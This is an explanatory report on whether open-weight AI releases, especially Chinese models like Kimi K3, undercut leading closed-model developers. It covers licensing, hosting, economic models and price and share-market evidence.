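# Open-weight AI models as a follower's means of undercutting the leaders

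## What an open-weight release is and why a follower might make one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A closed model is available only through the servers of its developer or a partner company. At the end of 2026, the most capable models, built by American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Those American companies and the United States are therefore the leaders, and China and its developers are the followers, although several other American companies are followers too.

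Training a strong model is expensive, and a follower that publishes one lets its rivals use it for free. One possible reason to do this is to undercut the leaders. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, from July 2026, describes a version of this in which cheap Chinese models take over most business work, American models become expensive niche products, and the investment behind them becomes hard to justify. In a longer version of the argument, the follower's home state also gains influence abroad, and dangerous capabilities spread to people whom nobody can supervise.

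### Weights and what a downloader can do with them

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the system predicts text well, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. The model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It computes a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

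The files can be very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. An ordinary hard disk can hold that, but the model can answer at a useful speed only if the weights are in the fast memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, has 80 gigabytes, so it takes twenty of them just to hold Kimi K3. Other open-weight models have fewer than a billion parameters and run on a laptop.

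A downloader can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, and can also change it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on one's own examples, such as a hospital's past discharge letters, which changes the weights. If the downloader publishes the fine-tuned model, it is called a derivative. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that the American start-up Deep Cogito made its Cogito v2.1 this way in November 2025, starting from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A downloader can also use the model for distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is possible through a closed service too, but the service's developer can notice the stream of requests and close the account.

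Anyone who downloads a model's weights is also free to change its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse, screen requests and answers on its servers, and ban users. When someone else runs the weights, only the trained refusals remain, and further training can alter those. The developer also cannot recall the model, because deleting the files from its own page does not remove the copies other people have downloaded.

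### Open weights, open source and API-only access

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, distinguishes models like Claude and GPT, which outsiders reach only through an API, from open-weight models and from fully open-source ones. An API lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The developer of an open-source model also publishes the training data and code, so that other people can study how the model was made and repeat the work. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is an example. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and fully open-source, because Nvidia publishes much of the training data but not all of it.

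Few well-known releases are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen, and none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In everyday usage, "open source" has a looser meaning. Moonshot called Kimi K3 an "open-source coding model" in a press release quoted by Fortune (2026), whereas Willison credited the company with keeping to "open weight" in its own materials.

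The distinction matters to a buyer who wants to know what went into a model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organizations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. Weights are enough to undercut a leader, though, because a customer who wants contracts summarised needs a working model, not the details of how it was made. The follower can keep some of those details to itself for use in its next model. How much followers withhold varies. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026) that Moonshot published a technical report and three of its training tools alongside Kimi K3's weights.

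Weights come with a licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0; both let anyone use, modify and sell the model. Other developers write their own conditions, such as a ban on certain uses, a requirement to display the model's name or, with Kimi K3, a separate agreement for large companies that sell access to the model. Lambert notes that courts have tested little of this licensing.

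### One request, two routes

Suppose a law firm's software has to summarise a 6,000-word contract in 600 words. If the firm uses a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the software sends the contract over the internet to OpenAI's API with a key that identifies the firm's account. OpenAI's servers split the text into roughly 8,000 tokens, run inference and return about 800 tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the summary costs 2.4 cents, plus the charge for any tokens the model uses to reason before it answers. OpenAI receives the money and pays for the chips and electricity. It can also technically read the contract, whatever it has promised about storage, and it can refuse the request or withdraw the model.

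If the firm hosts a model itself, it downloads the weights once, probably from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and loads them onto its own chips. The computation is then much the same, but the contract stays on the firm's machines and nobody charges by the token. The model's developer earns nothing and does not learn that the request took place. The firm pays for hardware, power and staff even when the machines are idle, so self-hosting suits an organization with enough work to keep them busy or a strong reason to keep its data secret.

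Many users of large open-weight models instead pay a hosting provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them, usually by the token. Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support for Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models through one interface, had seven providers for K3 that day. The developer may also sell access, as Amazon does with its open-weight model Ergo, which customers can rent through the company's cloud service Bedrock. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can also download Ergo and run it on their own hardware.

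| Route | Who earns from the request | Who can read it | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The developer or its partner | The developer or its partner | The developer or its partner |
| Open-weight model through its developer's API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model through a hosting provider | The provider; the developer only if an agreement gives it a share | The provider | The provider |
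| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Nobody per request; chip and power suppliers earn from the machines | The user | The user |

### From Llama to Kimi K3

Chinese developers began as users of an American open-weight model. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Many Chinese laboratories, trying to catch up, first built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from the university's AI institute. The main releases since then are these:

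- February 2023: Meta releases LLaMA. Llama 2 follows in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024.
- December 2024 and January 2025: DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, publishes V3 and then R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers.
- April 2025: Alibaba releases the Qwen3 family, seven months after Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 comes in February 2026.
- July 2025: Moonshot publishes Kimi K2. Baidu, another Chinese company that had kept its models closed, goes from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.
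- August 2025: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, while keeping its most capable models closed.
- July 2026: Moonshot announces Kimi K3 on the 16th and, as Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reported, releases the weights on the 27th.
- August 2026: Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, releases GLM-5.3.
- November 2026: Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had sold through its API since 23 October.
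- December 2026: Amazon releases Ergo.

How far behind this leaves the followers depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Measured on the day the weights came out, the lag has gone up and down, from 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons leave out models that the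 leaders have built but not released.

Results on individual tests vary much more. Amazon (2026) published results for its model Ergo beside those of competitors. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, while two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 71 each. On Terminal-Bench Science, the same Kimi model scored 35.7 and GPT-6 Astra 67.9. On coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training data, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6. Amazon had an interest in the outcome, but the results do not make its own model look good. They suggest that an open-weight model may replace a closed one well in some kinds of work and poorly in others.

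### The company's motive and the state's

A release can undercut the leaders without being meant to, and a company and its government may have different reasons for wanting one. A company might release weights because it is short of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argued in Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use servers that hosting providers have already built, so its model can spread further than its own chips would allow while it continues to sell subscriptions and API access. Chan thinks American export controls on chips strengthen this motive but do not fully explain it.

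A company with another product to sell has a different reason. Nvidia makes chips and Amazon rents out servers, and models are a complement to both, meaning that people use them together. Even without a national strategy, each company therefore stands to gain if models become commodities, available from so many rival suppliers that the price falls towards the cost of supplying them.

A state might have other motives, such as less dependence on foreign technology, faster use of AI in its own industry, or standing abroad. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Stanford HAI judges that Chinese government support has played a substantial part in the growth of open-weight models but is not the only cause. Hugging Face attributes the companies' similar choices to shared limits on computing power,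 cost and regulation, not to any agreement among them. The motives of a company and its government could also conflict. A company that caught up with the leaders might prefer to keep its next model closed and charge for it while its government still wanted the model to spread. Or a government might decide a model was too dangerous to publish while its developer still wanted the users.

### The claim, link by link

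The argument that open-weight releases undercut the leaders is really several claims, and each could be true or false on its own.

1. Release lowers prices. Several hosting providers can sell the same model and compete for customers, and the leaders have to charge less or lose the work that this model does well enough.
2. Lower prices cut the leaders' revenue and investment. For this to happen, extra use must not make up for the lower price, and investors must respond by putting less money into the next generation of models.
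3. Cheap models win adoption. People and companies, especially abroad, choose the follower's model because it costs little or because they can adapt it, and they go on using it after a trial.
4. Adoption becomes influence. Users come to rely on something the follower can still shape or withhold, such as later versions, technical standards or the slant of a model's answers.
5. The follower state gains. The benefit has to reach the government or the national economy, and not stop at the developer or at foreign hosting providers.
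6. Control over capabilities weakens. People whom a leader would have refused or banned can run a capable model themselves, without its safeguards, and neither its developer nor a government can take it back.

These effects do not all depend on one another. The leaders could lose revenue even if the follower state gained nothing from it, and a model could win users in places where the leaders had never sold much. The loss of control depends least on the other effects, since a sufficiently capable model and a few people with the means and the wish to misuse it are enough, even without a price war or mass adoption.

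## What economic theory predicts when a follower gives its model away

A company that publishes its weights gives up some of what it could have charged for them. Whether this makes business sense depends on what else the company sells. The free model hurts the leaders more when it can do more of the work their models do and when customers are willing to switch.

### Commoditizing the complement

The usual explanation for giving technology away comes from *Strategy Letter V* (Spolsky, 2002), an essay in which Spolsky asked why large, profit-seeking companies were paying programmers to write open-source software. His answer depends on complements, which are products used together, such as cars and petrol. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and need a room, so the hotels gain from the airlines' price cut. A company therefore wants the complements of its own product to be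 as cheap as possible, and the lowest price they can sustainably reach is that of a commodity. Spolsky concludes that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

Gwern's *Laws of Tech* describes a pattern in which a company tries to dominate one layer of a product while encouraging so much competition in a neighbouring layer that no rival monopolist can arise there. Microsoft did this with the personal computer. When it licensed its operating system to IBM, it made sure it could still sell the same system to others. Compaq and hundreds of other manufacturers then cloned IBM's machine, competition drove down the price of computers, and nearly every computer sold needed an operating system. IBM later did something similar as it turned into a consulting company. It spent millions on open-source business software because companies that use such software also buy advice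 about it.

The argument doesn't transfer easily to a follower in AI. The leader's model and the follower's model do the same job, so they are substitutes. If Moonshot forces OpenAI to cut its prices, customers have one less reason to use Moonshot. Pushing down the price of models makes sense only for a company that also sells a complement to them, as Nvidia and Amazon do, or as a maker of phones or factory equipment might.

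Spolsky's cautionary example is Sun Microsystems, which sold computers. Sun followed the rule when it gave away office software. But it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine and so made Sun's own computers easier to replace. With both software and hardware becoming commodities, Sun risked having nothing it could sell above the commodity price. A laboratory that publishes its models and sells only access to them is in a similar position.

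A company may also fund open-source software to defend itself. After AOL Time Warner bought Netscape, it kept paying for an open-source browser even though Microsoft's browser was already free. Spolsky's explanation is that AOL needed to stop Microsoft from gaining a complete monopoly, which Microsoft could have exploited in other ways, such as raising the price of Windows. By the same logic, a company or government that depends on AI might pay for an open model so that no foreign supplier can dictate terms later. But Spolsky concedes that the managers probably had no plan and went along with whatever the programmers proposed, so a release can look strategic in hindsight even if nobody planned it that way.

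### A conglomerate, a laboratory and a state

Alibaba comes closest to fitting the theory. It makes the Qwen models and rents out servers through Alibaba Cloud, so when models get cheaper and people use them more, some of the extra computing runs on its servers. Alibaba can benefit this way even when the cheap model is somebody else's, but it earns no server revenue from a customer who downloads Qwen and runs it on Amazon's servers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, makes the same point about Tencent and Xiaomi, which can earn money on models through their distribution, hardware and existing customers.

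Moonshot and other laboratories that mainly sell models need a different reason. One possibility is that a weaker model wouldn't sell well on closed terms anyway. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analysed this as a game between a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular field. The developer chooses a degree of openness, ω, between 0 and 1. More openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist, but it also leaves the specialist to pay for more of the computing. The developer's share of the joint revenue is

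εω + δ(1 − ω)

where δ is the share it can bargain for with a closed model and ε stands for the indirect benefits of openness, mainly reputation. A developer with a strong model does best to close it, because the model earns well without anyone's improvements. A developer with a weak model and little reputation to gain chooses something in between, since the specialist would not find the model worth adapting at full cost. Qiu and colleagues compared this with actual releases and found the same pattern: the more capable models had more closed components.

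The game has no rival developer, and a weak developer opens its model to attract one specialist. So when leaders keep their models closed and followers publish theirs, that is poor evidence of a plan to undercut the leaders, because the same pattern would appear without such a plan. The result also suggests that a follower that caught up would have less reason to publish.

A state can gain even if its laboratories lose money, provided that somebody keeps paying for the next model, because cheap models can help its factories, hospitals and software companies produce more. But factories in other countries can download the same weights, so the follower state gains an advantage over other states only if its own industry adopts the models faster or uses them better, or if it sells the machines that run them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) coined the term "strategic market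 openness" for the motives of AI companies that publish models, and argued that their contest for technological leadership may create useful spillovers for businesses that build on those models, wherever they are.

### Why the price falls towards the cost of hardware

Once a developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, it no longer controls the model's price. Taboga says the cost of renting AI chips limited what anyone could charge for serving DeepSeek R1.

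Suppose an open-weight model runs on eight chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each and together produce 10 million tokens an hour when fully busy. The hardware then costs $2 per million tokens. If the only hosting provider charges $6, a second can rent the same kind of chips, download the same model and charge $5. A third can charge $4, and so on, until the price barely covers the hardware, the staff and an ordinary profit. None of these providers trained the model, so they don't have to recover the cost of training. Competitors can't download a closed model, so its price falls only if customers consider another model good enough.

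Several things can keep the price above the floor. In this example, the cost rises to $4 per million tokens if chips stand idle half the time, which favours large providers with steady traffic. A licence can also limit who may sell the model, as Kimi K3's does for large companies. If chips are scarce, the floor itself rises because chip rents go up, and the chips' owners collect money that users would otherwise have saved.

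Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, provide a partial check. For 43 open-weight models sold through the developer's own API and by at least two other companies, they compared the developer's list price with the cheapest other host's. The developer charged more in 86 percent of the daily observations, and the median developer's price was about 3.7 times the cheapest host's. The gap varied greatly between companies. At the median, Alibaba charged nearly six times as much as the cheapest host, Moonshot about a quarter more and DeepSeek about a tenth more.

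These are list prices, so we can't tell from them how much anyone bought. Still, hosts clearly charge different prices for the same published model. Customers may pay extra for speed, reliability or a supplier they know, or they may not shop around. Competition can also be weak, since the median model in the wider data had only two hosts. The floor argument is better for predicting where a price is heading than what a given customer pays.

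### An invented market of 100 units

In another invented example, a leader sells 100 units of AI work at $10 each, and each unit costs it $4 to serve. It earns $1,000 in revenue and $600 in margin, and the margin has to pay for research and training. Of the 100 units, 70 are routine, such as summarising contracts, and 30 are hard enough to need the best model. Then a follower publishes a model that can do the routine work, and hosting providers sell it at $1.50 a unit.

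| | Before the open model | After it | After the leader adds a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard units the leader sells | 30 at $10 | 30 at $10 | 30 at $10 |
| Routine units the leader sells | 70 at $10 | 0 | 70 at $1.50 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $300 | $405 |
| Cost of serving | $400 | $120 | $190 |
| Margin | $600 | $180 | $215 |

If the leader loses all its routine work, revenue falls to $300 and margin to $180. To return to its earlier revenue and margin, it has to sell 100 hard units instead of 30, so demand for hard tasks must grow 3.3-fold. This could happen, because cheap routine work may let companies start projects that also contain hard steps, and a better model may make new kinds of work possible. But the growth has to come before the money for training runs out. If the next model costs $500 to train, the leader's margin would have covered it with $100 left over before the follower's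 release, but falls $320 short afterward.

The leader can't match the price with its big model without losing $2.50 on every unit. It can instead offer a small model that costs $1 a unit to serve and sell it at $1.50. The last column assumes that this wins back every routine customer, which is optimistic. Revenue recovers to $405, but margin reaches only $215, because each routine unit now earns 50 cents instead of $6. If the lower price doubled routine use, margin would still be only $250. The small model keeps the customers, who may later bring hard tasks, but it contributes little money towards the next training run.

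The customers save $595 on the routine work. This is more than the $420 of margin the leader loses, because the open model is also cheaper to run. The hosting providers take in $105. The follower earns nothing unless it is one of those providers or sells a complement. A release can therefore do a leader great damage while bringing the follower almost no money.

The leader might not lose all 70 units of routine work. Taboga argues that customers often buy an assembled service, not just a model: the model comes bundled with office software they already use, staff have learned the product, and the contract covers security and liability. These advantages would let the leader keep some routine work at $10, or at least above $1.50. But the leader could also earn less on the hard work. A customer who pays $10 for it is paying $8.50 extra for a better model, and each improvement in the open model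 makes that harder to justify. If the leader had to lower its price for hard work to $8, its margin on those 30 units would fall from $180 to $120.

### When openness pays: a two-period game

In the example, the customer is free to leave at any time. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies what changes when using a model makes a customer more attached to it. The game in the paper's November 2026 version has an incumbent developer, a company that builds an application on a model, the application's users, and an entrant developer that appears only in the second period.

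In the first period, the incumbent sets a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to make its model. Openness ranges from good documentation for a closed model to downloadable weights with tools and a liberal licence. The application company then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and a better application gets more use. In the second period, the entrant offers another model at the low fee, and the application company picks the more profitable of the two. Within the range that Xu and colleagues analyse, the incumbent can keep the application company as a customer only by charging the low fee too.

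Two kinds of knowledge from the first period affect this decision. The first is public. Tools, configurations and other material that the incumbent published also help the application company adapt the entrant's model. The second is private: the company's staff have learned how the incumbent's model behaves and where it fails, and this makes staying cheaper. In the second period both developers are fully open, so the application company stays if

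kQ₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is first-period use, k is how strongly use lowers the later cost of adapting the same model, and η₁ is the incumbent's first-period openness. The incumbent faces an awkward trade-off, because openness increases Q₁, which helps it keep the customer, and also raises η₁, which helps the customer leave.

Three strategies can be best, depending on k. In Harvest, learning is weak and the customer will leave anyway, so the incumbent charges the high fee, opens fully to encourage use now, and gives up the second period. In Defend, the customer is worth keeping, so the incumbent holds the high fee but restricts openness. In Dominate, learning is strong enough that a low fee pays for itself: the customer uses the model so much that it stays even though the incumbent is fairly open. With one set of values that Xu and colleagues use as an illustration, their formulas give these results:

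| Strength of learning, k | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | First-period use | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Incumbent |

So openness first drops sharply and then rises again as customers become more attached. A company that opens its model might therefore either expect to lose its customers or be confident of keeping them.

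The openness trap can arise when a government requires full openness. An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. It switches to Harvest and raises the fee, and in the example with k at 0.25, first-period use falls from 5.1 to 3.1. In the second period the customer benefits, because the entrant's model is now cheaper to adapt. The trap exists when the first-period loss is larger than the second-period gain. With the values in the table, the formulas give a trap only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267, the very top of the range that Xu and colleagues consider. At lower values of k, the requirement raises total welfare or leaves it unchanged. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear when the customer can carry its experience over to another model.

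A follower can learn less from this game than the names of the strategies suggest, because the strategies are the incumbent's. Xu and colleagues call the entrant a "price-competitive follower", but they assume that it charges the low fee. The entrant is fully open because the game ends after the second period, so it has no later rival to fear. The game therefore cannot show that being cheap and open is a good strategy for a follower.

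The theory implies that a leader with moderately attached customers has good reason to publish less if what it publishes helps rivals. Xu and colleagues mention that Meta, after years of releasing Llama weights, withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026, though this alone doesn't show why. The condition for staying also suggests that a follower should make its model easy to swap in, so that customers still benefit from their experience with the leader's model. Once a follower such as Moonshot or Alibaba has customers to lose to the next entrant, it faces the same choice as the leader about how much to publish.

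Two assumptions limit the comparison further. The game assumes that the rival models are about equally capable, whereas followers usually trail. It also assumes that the developer controls the price of its service, so Harvest can combine full openness with a high fee. If the weights are permissively licensed, other hosting providers could undercut that fee. The assumption has some support in the game's reference case, Alibaba's Qwen models on Alibaba Cloud, where Alibaba seems able to list prices well above the cheapest host's, but it fits DeepSeek much less well.

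### An open rival that keeps improving

In the game, the incumbent's model faces one new competitor, but real competitors arrive almost every week, so each model loses its value quickly. Zhang and colleagues measured this using weekly data from the marketplace OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The median frontier model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of the end of its launch phase. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what such models lost in their first year. Price changes by older models accounted for almost none of the loss, because developers rarely change a price after release. An open-weight release may therefore hurt the leader even if the leader never visibly cuts its price, because customers move to a newer and cheaper model.

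In their theory, buyers choose between the closed models and an open-weight option that sells at the bare cost of serving it. Each option's share depends on its capability and price relative to all the others. From this Zhang and colleagues derive how fast a closed developer would lose share to the open option if every closed developer stopped improving:

rate of loss = θ × s₀ × g

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s₀ is the open option's share of the market, and g is how fast the frontier advances. The paper's estimates are 2.74, 0.19 and 1.03, with capability measured in standard deviations across models. The result is 0.53 log points a year, so a developer would lose about 41 percent of its share in a year to the open option alone.

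The pressure grows as open models catch up. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. If the open option in the theory improves by the same amount, its share rises to 0.39 and the loss rises to 1.09 log points, or about 66 percent, a year. Buyers gain the equivalent of 18 to 49 percent of their annual spending, depending on how sensitive they are to price.

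A developer that improves its model takes some business from rivals, which benefits the developer but not society, and gives buyers benefits it can't charge for. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the business taken from rivals is worth 0.74 times the uncharged benefits, so developers invest less than would be best for everyone. A closer open rival lowers this ratio to 0.51, so a better free alternative leaves a leader's private reward further below what its progress is worth to others. This supports the second link in the undercutting argument, from lower revenue to lower investment, although it concerns the incentive to invest and not the amount investors put in.

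In the theory, s₀ is the share of an open-weight model sold at cost, but in the data it is the share of free services, small models without benchmark scores and everything else the researchers could not match. It excludes paid versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known open-weight models, which count as ordinary competitors, so the 41 percent does not measure what Chinese releases take from American companies. The formula also assumes that the frontier keeps advancing after every closed developer has stopped, with the open option following at a fixed distance. A follower that learns from the leaders, by distillation or by reading their papers, would probably slow down if they stopped.

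Buyers on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of a program, and few of them are large companies with negotiated contracts. Even so, Zhang and colleagues find that half of the adjustment to a change in the market takes about five and a half weeks, because buyers test a new model on their own work first. A bank that has spent months approving one model would take much longer to switch.

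### Open-source software as a precedent

Open-source software has been a test of the same economics since the 1990s. Companies and volunteers gave away an operating system (Linux), a web server (Apache) and databases such as MySQL. Taboga interprets this history as showing that free software expanded demand, divided the market and moved value towards infrastructure, support, distribution and customer relationships. It did not wipe out the industry's profits, although companies that relied on selling what had become free could still lose heavily. Foster observes that the most profitable cloud and platform companies often run on open-source software.

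Companies that gave software away did well when they had something to sell alongside it. Such a complement helps only if customers buy it from the company that paid for the free product. Red Hat sold subscriptions, support and training around Linux, which it did not own. The owners of MySQL published the database but charged companies that wanted to build it into closed products. Kimi K3's licence has a similar purpose. Netscape followed Spolsky's rule by giving away its browser to sell server software, but the server business did poorly and Netscape's new owner dropped it.

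Established sellers kept their customers where switching was a nuisance. Sun's StarOffice was free, but people stayed with Microsoft Office because they knew it and their documents worked in it. Spolsky says he avoided a better free browser because one keyboard shortcut was different. A hard drive is easier to switch, since it can move from an IBM machine to a Dell and work immediately. A model that a program calls through an API is more like the hard drive, while a chatbot or office assistant that people use every day is more like Office. These precedents suggest that leaders will lose API business sooner than they lose consumers and large organizations.

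It also suggests that much of the money may go to the owners of the servers. Spolsky thought it very hard for hardware to commoditize software. Rickard (2021), in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era*, argued that cloud computing had reversed this, because companies that rent out machines gain when the software on them is free. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest of these companies, so a Chinese open-weight model could well add to American cloud revenue. Losses on their investments in the leaders may offset these gains. Taboga notes that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

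Unlike another copy of Linux, which costs almost nothing to run, a large model needs expensive chips for every answer, so the price of using one can fall a long way but not to zero. Linux also has many companies and volunteers sharing the work of development, and what they did last year remains useful. A large open-weight model usually comes from one company's training run, and the changes users make to their own copies aren't automatically added to the original. Newer models take most of its business within a year, so a follower has to keep paying for new training runs to go on undercutting the leaders.

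## What prices, markets and revenues show

If open-weight releases undercut the leaders, prices should fall wherever an open model can do the work, and the leaders should then earn less and invest less. Some prices fell in the summer of 2026, within weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and the company has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

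### Two Chinese releases and two market falls

Share prices react first, because investors can trade on a release months before any company's accounts reflect it. Taboga compared share price movements around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly a week later, once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated, so Taboga measured the change from the close of trading on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Prices reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately, so Taboga measured that change from the close on 15 July, the day before the announcement, to the close on 17 July.

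| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
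| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 the news was about cost. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and trial runs, and later analyses questioned it. But if strong models really cost so little, the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips than investors had assumed.

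Moonshot made no such claim for Kimi K3, and its prices were not far below the leaders'. Taboga thinks investors learned that there was one more credible supplier at roughly the existing price. Shares in two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell the most. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then, and MiniMax sold something similar. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong models but have other large businesses, and none of them lost more than 1.3 percent. Investors marked down other followers far more than any American company, which counts against seeing the release as a blow to the leaders.

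Taboga does not claim that either release caused these moves. Both windows were during earnings season, when companies report their profits. In July, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The release's effect could also have been larger than the observed fall. For example, if good earnings lifted a share by 2 percent while Kimi K3 pushed it down by 5 percent, the table would show a fall of only 3 percent.

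Event studies usually try to remove the general movement of the market from each company's return, but Taboga's figures are unadjusted. Subtracting the fall in the Nasdaq 100, a crude adjustment, leaves Nvidia down about 14 percentage points in January 2025 but only 1.5 points in July 2026, when it fell less than chip companies as a group. Zhipu's fall is too large to be explained by the market's movement, although a single share can fall for reasons specific to the company. Taboga also took the dates from market commentary, which had identified the days when prices moved, so a large fall in the R1 window is partly a result of how the window was chosen. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are even less reliable, because they come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges.

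Averaging over many releases should partly cancel out unrelated news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) takes this approach with bonds of different maturities. But for ten-year bonds, the moves around open and closed releases already differed by a statistically significant amount thirteen days before the release date, which the releases can't explain unless word had leaked.

Share prices reflect expectations, which may be wrong. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025, just after R1 came out, and $82 billion in the same three months a year later. Even if R1 reduced the number of chips needed for each answer, people wanted so many more answers that total demand for chips grew.

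### The price of a token and the cost of a task

At launch, output from Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens, half as much as output from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and some models write many more than others before they answer.

Artificial Analysis runs the same suite of tests on each model and totals the cost. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on the suite, while the median model produced about 63 million. At $15 per million, Kimi K3's output tokens cost $1,950, four fifths of its total bill of $2,437. At the same price, the median number of output tokens would have cost $945.

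| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of running the suite | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 / $6 | $640 | 52 |

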